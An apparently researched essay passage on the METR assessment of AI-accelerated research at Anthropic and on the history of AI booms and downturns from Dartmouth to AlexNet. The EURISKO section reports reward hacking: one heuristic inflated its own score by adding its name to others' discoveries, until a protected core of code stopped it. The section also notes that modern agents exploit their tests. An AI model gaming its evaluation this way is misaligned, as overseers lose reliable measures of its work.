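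Even if the polls are right, the feedback may be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose the uplift rose from 6 to 12 in about four months, while Anthropic's models gained 9 points at the new rate. Under Cunningham and colleagues' method, a self-sustaining loop requires research effort to double with every 4.5 points when r is 1. Here it doubled over 9 points, so the strength of the loop is about 0.5, even if labour is the only input that matters. Raising r to 1.89 brings the strength to 0.95, just below the threshold of 1, and giving experiments half the weight halves both numbers. This calculation treats a point on Anthropic's index as equal to a point on Epoch AI's, which may not be correct. But it shows that progress can double without the loop sustaining itself, if chips and staff also keep growing.

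### Other explanations for the rise

Part of the rise could be explained by Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can copy methods that others have already proved, so for a while it can improve faster than the leaders without any help from AI. If Anthropic was 10 points behind in October 2025 and gained 13 points a year on its rivals, it would have drawn level in about nine months. Catching up would also help to explain why the public index shows no doubling for the industry as a whole. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had the highest public score on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, and the models that raised METR's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 came later, when Anthropic had no public leader left to copy.

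The old rate may also have been unusually low, which METR lists among the main limitations of its report. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention the related worry that Anthropic understated its past progress. If the models had really been gaining 18 points a year instead of 14, a current rate of 27 would be 1.5 times the old one instead of about twice, close to the 1.4 that METR gets when it includes other companies' models. Headlines about doubled progress generally leave out this possibility, though it falls within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

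Salvaggio's worry about benchmarks also applies to the AECI, which favours tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. This bias matters less for compounding than for the wider economy, since much of AI research consists of writing and running code that a computer can check. But the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were poor at choosing what to investigate. If that choice is now what limits research, doubled progress on the AECI will feed back into research less than it appears to.

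The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that faster-growing inputs explain much of the rise. METR's confidence about training compute addresses only part of this explanation, since staff, data and the chips used for experiments are inputs too. Experiment compute is the hardest of these to dismiss, because a company can give researchers many more chips to test ideas on while its training runs grow at a steady rate. Algorithms would then improve faster without any help from AI. METR saw data on staffing as well as compute, so it may have checked this, but the public can't see how large the effect was.

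METR thinks it may also be underestimating the acceleration if it gives too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, to the further automation of research, or to cases where AI's real-world effects have grown faster than the AECI. Neither set of concerns obviously outweighs the other.

METR studied only one company. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but on its own version of the index OpenAI has reported a rate only slightly above the public trend. Anthropic may get more out of its models, or it may have started from a lower rate. Since both companies have agents, the contrast makes it harder to attribute the whole difference between Anthropic's two periods to them.

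### The redactions and METR's independence

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

Readers can see the AECI estimate, its interval, the effect of different analysis choices and METR's conclusions. They can't check why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, how it judged possible bottlenecks, or what other signs of acceleration it found. Without those other signs, the figure of about twice is harder to interpret. If they consist of several independent measures that all doubled, the case is much stronger than the AECI alone. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible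 interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable defence of hiding a training method, but a less convincing one for hiding summary figures, such as the growth of experiment compute relative to an earlier year, because competitors would learn much less from them.

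METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, and Mother Jones reports that critics therefore doubt whether it can act as a check on the company. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses but accepts free use of their models. In October Anthropic began a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. These terms would be clearly better than those of the November report if Anthropic interprets the exceptions narrowly.

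Salvaggio points to the timing of Anthropic's share sale. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company planned to go public later in November, in what could be the largest share offering ever. An outside report that Anthropic's AI is doubling the pace of its research would presumably help sell the shares, and the company controlled which evidence the public saw. The timing is a good reason not to accept the figures on Anthropic's word. But the conclusion was METR's, and it supported an acceleration more strongly than Anthropic's own public estimate in August. McCandlish also says the work with METR began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress.

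### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Whether the true figure is 1.7 or 2 matters in practice because Anthropic has set itself a threshold at 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, describes a point at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for this. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Rodriguez says that by the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

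In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the section's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work.

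Anthropic stated in its next risk report, in August, that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that it might plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the version's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been a more informative description than "less than 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early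 warning threshold.

The system card for Opus 5.5 in September gave only a lower limit of 1.5 times, so Anthropic could be on either side of the threshold. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it.

The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic has reached the policy's threshold of a doubling. The central AECI estimate is 1.9, just below the threshold, and its interval extends well to both sides of 2. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past, whereas METR compares it with an average over 19 months. If Anthropic had one unusually good stretch before AI contributed much, the ratio under the policy would be lower than METR's. And if the policy counts only the acceleration caused by AI, a doubling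 would shrink to about 1.67 at METR's figure of 80%. But the policy lets Anthropic judge by expected as well as observed progress, and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. A company that sees no bottleneck ahead and expects its models to keep taking on more of the research would then find it hard to argue that it is still below the threshold.

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. He promised it would cover the speed of progress inside the company, where the company stood relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and new safety and security measures.

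## The first AI boom and its funding cuts, 1956–1980

The researchers who gave artificial intelligence its name already hoped that machines would improve themselves. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, studying how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these goals within the summer. They accepted that existing computers might be too slow and their memory too small, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of them.

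The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the workshop, and the American military paid for most of the AI research that followed. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that, by some accounts, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, outspent all the world's other funders of AI combined. MIT and Stanford received most of this money, without formal competition or any promise of specific results. MIT received $2.2 million in 1963, according to Techopedia.

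### What the early programs could do

In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. The program worked backwards from the theorem, using rules of thumb to decide which steps to try.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM learned from playing. It scored each position with a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces, then looked a few moves ahead and adjusted the weights if the look-ahead gave a different score. Better weights made its next scores more accurate. By 1959 it could learn in about ten hours to play better than Samuel. This feedback loop improved only the weights. Samuel had supplied the list of features and the learning method, and the best human players still beat the program easily in the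 mid-1960s.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons, used labelled examples to learn to sort patterns. In a 1958 demonstration, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

The most impressive program of the period was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. A user could type ordinary English sentences about a simulated table of coloured blocks. SHRDLU moved the blocks as instructed, flagged commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had done earlier.

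### Why the results did not extend

Many of these programs searched through possible sequences of steps. With b options at each step, there are b^d sequences of d steps, so the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. The table shows how long checking them all would take at a million sequences a second, faster than computers of the time could manage.

| Steps | Ten options per step | Three options per step |
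|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| 15 | 32 years | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 3.2 million years | 58 minutes |

If a program has ten options at each step, a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Even exponential growth in computing power would therefore add only a fixed number of steps each year. The British mathematician James Lighthill called this problem the combinatorial explosion, and thought that failure to recognise its implications was a general cause of the field's disappointments. His survey of AI opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains replies from four other scientists.

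Rules of thumb, or heuristics, help by ruling out most of the options. If they reduce ten options to three at each step, the computer can search about twice as far. But as Lighthill pointed out, people had to supply these rules from their own knowledge of each subject. The chess programs of 1972 played like good club players because people had worked out how to score a position. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules, worked well because its developers had carefully studied the relevant chemistry. Neither success helped much with other subjects, so researchers had to start nearly from scratch each time, which made it hard for progress to compound.

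Translation programs made mistakes because they lacked this kind of knowledge. *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by ALPAC, a US government advisory committee, includes four machine translations of a Russian article on space biology. Russian uses the same word for "onion" and "bow", and two of the programs printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants. Another translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and "cells of different tissues" came out as "cages of different fabrics". A human translator avoids these mistakes because they know what biologists study. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, wrote that the field had reached a "semantic barrier" and that machines would have to understand what they were translating.

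The founders had also been too optimistic about computing power. Lighthill reported that a large computer was barely powerful enough for SHRDLU to hold a slow conversation about its blocks. A program that could discuss more of the world would have to search much more knowledge, so the combinatorial explosion would make the shortage of computing power worse.

Perceptrons had a different problem. A single-layer perceptron with two inputs multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it should answer yes when exactly one input is on. When both are off, the total is zero and the answer should be no, so θ can't be negative. Each input must be enough by itself, so both weights must exceed θ:

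w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, so w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ

The perceptron will therefore also output yes when both inputs are on, which is wrong, and training cannot fix this. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding a second layer of neurons solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no widely known, practical way to train one.

### Machine translation loses its funding

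Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its main source of money. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating selected Russian sentences into good English. ALPAC called these early translations "deceptively encouraging" and found them more readable than mid-1960s programs' translations of ordinary scientific articles. The demonstration had used simple sentences, which hid the problem of choosing between meanings.

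By 1965 the US government had spent $19.8 million on machine translation research, including $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. The Air Force still needed people to correct its machine translations, and the combined process cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per thousand English words, and ALPAC judged its work better and faster.

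The uncorrected translations were much cheaper to produce but hard to use. In one test on physics papers, people who read them were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than people who read human translations. Correcting the machine output helped, but in another experiment it took translators about as long as translating the original. The government also had no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through its Washington employment office, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

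The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, but it did not want to end research on language and computers. John Pierce, its chairman, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics as basic science. The government had spent an average of about $2 million a year on machine translation over the previous decade. Pierce wrote the recommendation because officials feared that people would read the report as a reason to stop funding the whole subject.

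The fear was reasonable. In a later review of the report, Hutchins (1996) notes that most of the money for language processing had gone to full-scale machine translation, so a cut there affected much of the field. In a *Science* news article, Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions with machine translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Some research continued, and Pangeanic, a translation company, considers the report's impact somewhat exaggerated.

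### The Pentagon changes its terms

ARPA's funding had depended on officials willing to support good researchers and let them choose their own problems. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment became law in 1969 and barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. kube-dojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* identifies the amendment as section 203 of Public Law 91-121. Haigh dates a similar restriction on ARPA to 1973. The agency, by then renamed DARPA, demanded clearer military reasons for its grants and attached more conditions to them.

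These laws applied to all defence research and were not a judgement on AI. AI was unusually exposed to them because one agency provided so much of its funding and the field had few commercial products to attract other sponsors.

DARPA's work on speech shows that meeting a technical target did not guarantee more money. Between 1971 and 1976 the agency spent about $15 million on programs to understand spoken sentences, aiming for a vocabulary of 1,000 words with less than 10% error. In 1972 Lighthill wrote that speech recognition that learned from many speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. In 1976 Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and correctly interpreted about 95% of test sentences.

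DARPA nevertheless decided not to fund a second five-year programme. Harpy met the target partly by accepting only sentences that followed a restrictive grammar, which left few possible words at each point. It was also too slow for conversation. DARPA had reason to doubt that these results would soon lead to a useful system, but the decision was not a response to a lack of progress. Its spending on speech collapsed just as the programs reached their best results, so spending is a misleading measure of their progress.

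### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Lighthill to review AI because it was receiving more and more requests for money. He was an expert on fluid dynamics, not AI, and spent two months reading and talking to researchers. McCarthy writes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's report was meant to help the council decide on these requests. Haigh writes that the council specifically wanted a justification for withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. The published report doesn't show whether Haigh is right, because Lighthill removed his comments on particular British research.

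Lighthill supported work on automation for specific purposes, such as assembling products or analysing chemicals, and on computer models of the brain and human psychology. He thought both had made respectable progress, though less than researchers had hoped. He was much more critical of work on general-purpose robots and problem solving, which was supposed to connect the two. He argued that programs did well only with detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject, and that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

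Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that this connecting work was in fact basic research on intelligence. He wrote that everybody in the field already knew about the combinatorial explosion, and that finding ways around it was one of the aims of the research. He also claimed, without offering a measure, that progress on expressing knowledge in programs "seems to be accelerating rather than decelerating".

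Sutherland described a plausible way for progress to build on itself. AI researchers had created programming languages that made the next AI programs easier to write. Winograd, for instance, could write SHRDLU because others at MIT had developed the language PLANNER. Sutherland called the work "a boot-strapping operation" and wanted Britain to buy a computer that could run the latest American software. This feedback was weak, like that in any field that makes its own tools, because SHRDLU could not help anyone design a better PLANNER.

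Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill and thought AI researchers were taking credit for ideas others had developed earlier. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who also worked at Edinburgh, accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology but argued that programs were valuable as precise theories of how people think. Michie objected that Lighthill had not consulted leading researchers in the United States, where the AI effort was at least twenty times as large as Britain's. That was a serious omission in a report on the whole field, although Michie had an interest in the outcome.

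Lighthill's critics had a weaker case on Britain. Even Sutherland thought that much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He recommended sending young researchers to the United States and supporting the few people in Britain who could do first-class work, but advised against immediately spending a large sum such as £1 million.

A later preface to the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but Britain did not attempt another major national effort until 1982. The report's effect outside Britain is much less clear. American funding was already changing for other reasons, and Haigh doubts that criticism of one controversial laboratory caused an international collapse.

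### Did the field shrink?

Popular histories often combine these events into a "first AI winter", which Techopedia dates to 1974–1980. Haigh checked this story against the membership records of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew about 23% a year during what was supposedly the worst part of the winter, compared with about 19% a year before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

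| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| American machine translation projects | Only a small number left by 1967 |
| British support for AI | Confidence fell after 1973 and stayed low for almost a decade |
| DARPA's speech programme | About $15 million in 1971–1976, then no second programme |
| SIGART membership | Rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978 |
| International AI conference | Nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977 |
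| Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English books | Rose steadily from 1970 to 1980 |

The phrase count comes from Google's collection of digitised books, so it measures how often people wrote about AI, not how many research papers they published. Haigh adds, in slides from a talk, that the 1970s were important for AI textbooks and that universities increasingly taught AI as part of computer science. Researchers also founded an independent national AI association in 1979.

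SIGART membership doesn't measure funding or progress either. Joining was much cheaper than running a laboratory, and many members worked in other fields and thought AI might be useful to them. The group could have tripled while the average researcher had less money and a slower computer. Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered, and presents his figures as a first step. The figures are still strong evidence against a general loss of interest, which is half of what people usually mean by an AI winter.

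Haigh suggests a reason the story of a winter spread anyway. The researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had the most ARPA money to lose, and they and their students were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Growth at less famous universities received less attention in the field's histories.

The decade also shows that adding researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress. Between 1973 and 1978 far more people took an interest in AI, and programs got better at particular tasks, but nobody found a general way around the combinatorial explosion or the need to supply knowledge by hand. Researchers increasingly concentrated on the second problem, and their success with narrow subjects attracted the investment behind the next boom. In the following column, Haigh reserves the term "AI winter" for the downturn after that boom, in the late 1980s.

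## Expert systems, the second downturn and the deep learning boom

Expert systems drove the second AI boom. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists to one narrow kind of problem. It keeps a list of facts about the case, finds a rule whose conditions match them, carries out the rule's action, and starts again with the updated facts. The best-known commercial example is XCON, which worked out how to assemble computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), describes how he built it at Carnegie Mellon University and gives one of its rules. Simplified, it is:

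If the next circuit board connects terminals to the computer, the board has no panel space yet, and enough slots of the right type are free, then check for panel space.

### Why XCON paid

Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were unique. Technical editors had to check every order for missing or incompatible parts, which held up production. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) reports that many earlier attempts to automate the work had failed.

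XCON took about 1,000 steps to process an order, with an average of three possible paths at each step. That makes about 10^477 possible sequences, too many for any program to search through. XCON hardly needed to search, because Digital's specialists could supply enough knowledge for it to pick the right component at each step without going back.

The first version of XCON had 250 rules and took three months of one person's time. It could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. In a test on 50 orders, XCON made 12 mistakes, but ten of them were in details that the human staff didn't work out.

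By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital about $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook puts the saving at $40 million. Either amount was well under 1% of Digital's revenue at the time, but an excellent return on a program that took less than a person-year to make usable.

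McDermott was also lucky to have started with Digital's VAX computers instead of its older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought Digital would probably never have adopted the program if he had started with the PDP-11.

### The cost of keeping rules up to date

XCON kept growing, to 2,500 rules by 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that about half of the rules changed every year, which works out at about 60 a week. XCON still performed well, but it became harder to change and improve as it grew, which is close to the opposite of compounding. Digital was writing a successor in a new programming language.

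Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later trained maintenance staff with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. A smaller company with fewer orders to check could easily have spent more on such staff than the system saved it.

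Expert systems also had no general knowledge and usually couldn't detect that a case lay outside their rules. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty car. People could add a rule to exclude cars, but they couldn't anticipate every strange case.

Grandon Gill's *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995) followed up nearly a hundred commercial systems built before 1987 and found that only about a third were still in active use in 1992. The others usually fell out of use because developers left, users never accepted the system, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because of technical failure.

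Accounts written during the boom are more positive. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, 1988) profiles users including IBM, American Express and Toyota, but Feigenbaum was writing about successes and had helped found companies that sold expert systems. Some good systems may also have stayed secret. Software Memories' *AI memories* describes a United Airlines employee claiming at a 1984 conference that a pricing system was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The writer assumed the employee had misspoken, though others there believed him, and says United didn't let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time.

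### Three government programmes

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. All three covered more than expert systems. Much of the money went to chips, parallel computers and software tools, so the budgets in the table overstate what governments spent on AI.

| Programme | Budget | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
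| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | Over ¥50 billion (roughly $400 million) | Parallel computers that could reason with logic and converse in ordinary language | Working prototypes with almost no commercial use |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US, 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | A self-driving military vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval battle planner | Missed most of its military goals, but advanced parallel computing and planning software |
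| Alvey, Britain, from 1983 | £350 million, including £200 million of public money | A stronger British industry in chips, software and expert systems | More cooperation between companies and universities, little commercial gain |

The Japanese researchers built parallel computers designed for logical reasoning. But by 1992 ordinary computers had improved so much that few customers had reason to buy a specialised one, and nobody had found a way to turn faster logical reasoning into fluent conversation. The government eventually gave the software away.

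In the United States, DARPA's self-driving vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions but was far from ready for battlefield use. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as clever programming and cut AI funding sharply. One planning program, DART, later scheduled military transport during the Gulf War. DARPA claimed afterward that DART alone had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI over 30 years. Even if that claim is generous, it suggests that the research was worth more than Schwartz's cuts would indicate.

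### The collapse of the Lisp machine market

Most AI researchers in the United States wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers of the early 1980s, so companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive computers designed to run it. According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, these machines were the main development environment for expert systems until personal computers became a practical alternative.

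Their advantage couldn't last. If a special design makes a computer five times as fast, and ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, the lead disappears in about three and a half years unless the specialist company can afford to keep redesigning its product. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year. Symbolics, which had sold about $100 million of products in 1986, shrank until it filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

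The companies that sold expert-system software had to rewrite it for cheaper computers while their customers were discovering how expensive it was to maintain. *The Brain Makers* (1994), Newquist's history of the industry, counts more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been sold by the end of 1993. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from over 5,000 in the mid-1980s to about 2,000 in the early 1990s. This downturn was broader than the one in the 1970s, when membership of the field's main society kept rising through the funding cuts.

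The second downturn was partly a change of label, because banks, insurers and manufacturers kept using rules in ordinary software but stopped calling it AI. The Lisp machine makers, which supplied AI researchers, failed because computers were improving quickly, and that improvement helped AI research.

### EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own methods

People had to write the rules for expert systems, so a program that could write useful rules for itself would have removed the main limit on the technology. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, spent years trying to build one.

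His first attempt, AM (1976), started with ideas from set theory and used 243 heuristics to explore mathematics. One was to define a new concept for the overlap when some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) shows how this heuristic led AM to prime numbers. AM found that some factorisations were pairs, defined a category for them, and checked which numbers fell into it. It then restricted addition to primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers.

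AM's run of discoveries didn't last, and Lenat at first attributed this to its inability to find new heuristics. In *EURISKO* (1983), he later explained that AM worked by altering short pieces of Lisp code. Many mathematical ideas can be written very briefly in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a new and sensible concept. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, most changes produced nonsense. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) concludes that much of AM's apparent creativity came from the choice of Lisp rather than from the program itself.

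EURISKO, Lenat's next program, could also alter its heuristics. His early attempts failed because the heuristics were long blocks of code, and changing one almost always broke it. Over six years he divided them into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. EURISKO eventually suggested some new kinds of part, but people had done most of the redesign.

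#### What it achieved

EURISKO's most famous success was at Traveller, a space war game with over a hundred pages of rules. Each player in a national tournament had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. EURISKO simulated a battle between two fleets, proposed rules to explain why one had won, checked them against earlier battles, and used the rules that held up to guide its next designs.

Most players in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of its ships and 5 of the enemy's. After the fourth exchange, EURISKO had 46 ships left and its opponent had one. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast, unarmoured ships.

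EURISKO's second win is better evidence of self-improvement than its first. The new rules made many of its old designs illegal or useless, but it could still apply a general heuristic it had found in 1981, that the best design was usually nearly but not quite extreme, and this made the next round of work easier.

But Lenat had a large part in both wins. He typed in 146 concepts about the game and supplied a reasonable starting fleet. While EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, he reviewed its results about every 12 hours, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that even 40% may be too generous to the program, because Lenat was promoting his software.

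Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. This was a good way to win the game, but Lenat accepted that it had little to do with real naval design.

EURISKO also helped design three-dimensional computer chips, using about ten times as many hours as it had on Traveller. Roughly one candidate in 500 was interesting, and one small device could compute two logical functions at once. In a simulation of biological evolution, animals improved quickly when heuristics guided their mutations but hardly at all when the mutations were random.

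#### Why the gains ran out

EURISKO did much worse in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new method specific to mathematics. Lenat thought that mathematicians might already have found everything such shallow exploration could find. EURISKO did best in subjects that people had barely explored and that took little computation to simulate. It needed a new set of hand-written concepts for each subject.

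Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO at MIT, identifies a more general problem. A discovery program gets stuck unless it can use its new concepts to build the next ones. AM made its biggest advance when one heuristic took it from lists to numbers, but the numbers were too simple in structure for that heuristic to work on them, so the heuristic never produced another such advance.

EURISKO was also bad at making important changes to itself. Lenat let it edit the code that controlled its operation, but these edits always caused bugs. One heuristic earned almost the highest possible score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat could stop this only by protecting a small core of code from changes. Another heuristic recommended deleting all heuristics that the machine had written, and that heuristic was among the first EURISKO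 deleted.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) draws the lesson that self-improving programs need a reliable way to judge their own changes. Modern systems have the same problem when they learn to exploit their tests. But they start with far more general knowledge than EURISKO had, so EURISKO's failure to keep improving is weak evidence of where they will stop.

#### How far anyone can check the results

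For 40 years other researchers had to rely mainly on Lenat's papers, because he kept EURISKO's code private. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure for the field because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. Lenat and Haase analysed both programs in some detail, but outsiders could not use either analysis to rerun the original.

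This changed in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the files in an archive of old Stanford computers. The archive had kept them behind a password while Lenat was alive. A volunteer then got EURISKO to run with almost no changes, and the Medley Interlisp Project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* confirms that it works on the project's revived version of Lisp.

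EURISKO's results still need to be replicated, even with a working program. Repeating the Traveller runs without Lenat's daily choices would show how much EURISKO could do alone. Running it with and without its new heuristics would show whether each batch helped it find the next one sooner. The modern agent AIDE² needs the same test.

### What kept improving through the downturn

The developments that led to the next boom continued despite the field's loss of money and prestige after 1987. If processing power doubled every two years, it grew nearly 6,000-fold between 1987 and 2012. Researchers also turned to statistical methods, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Speech recognisers estimated which words were most likely to have produced a sound. Around 1990 a team at IBM trained a translation program on Canadian parliamentary records, which exist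 in English and French. Such a program could learn which meaning of a word fitted a sentence from how human translators had handled similar sentences.

Neural networks also improved. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, which solved the old problem of training more than one layer of artificial neurons. The method measures the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. It then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. By the late 1990s a network developed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues was reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States. But larger networks needed more computing power and more labelled examples than most researchers had, and many preferred other statistical methods.

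Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues supplied the examples with ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that they released in 2009. An annual competition used 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses at what each test image showed, and the table gives the share of images for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Winner's error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28% |
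| 2011 | 26% |
| 2012 | 15% |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The runner-up, which used older methods, still had an error rate of 26%. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. The basic method was more than 20 years old, although the team improved it in several ways.

AlexNet therefore shows that progress can speed up suddenly without help from AI. Gamers had paid for the development of the chips, people had labelled the photographs, and a small team combined them with an old idea. The field quickly attracted researchers and money. Attendance at NeurIPS, the leading conference on neural networks, rose from under 2,000 in 2012 to about 13,000 in 2019, three years before ChatGPT popularized language models.

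### The money in the present boom

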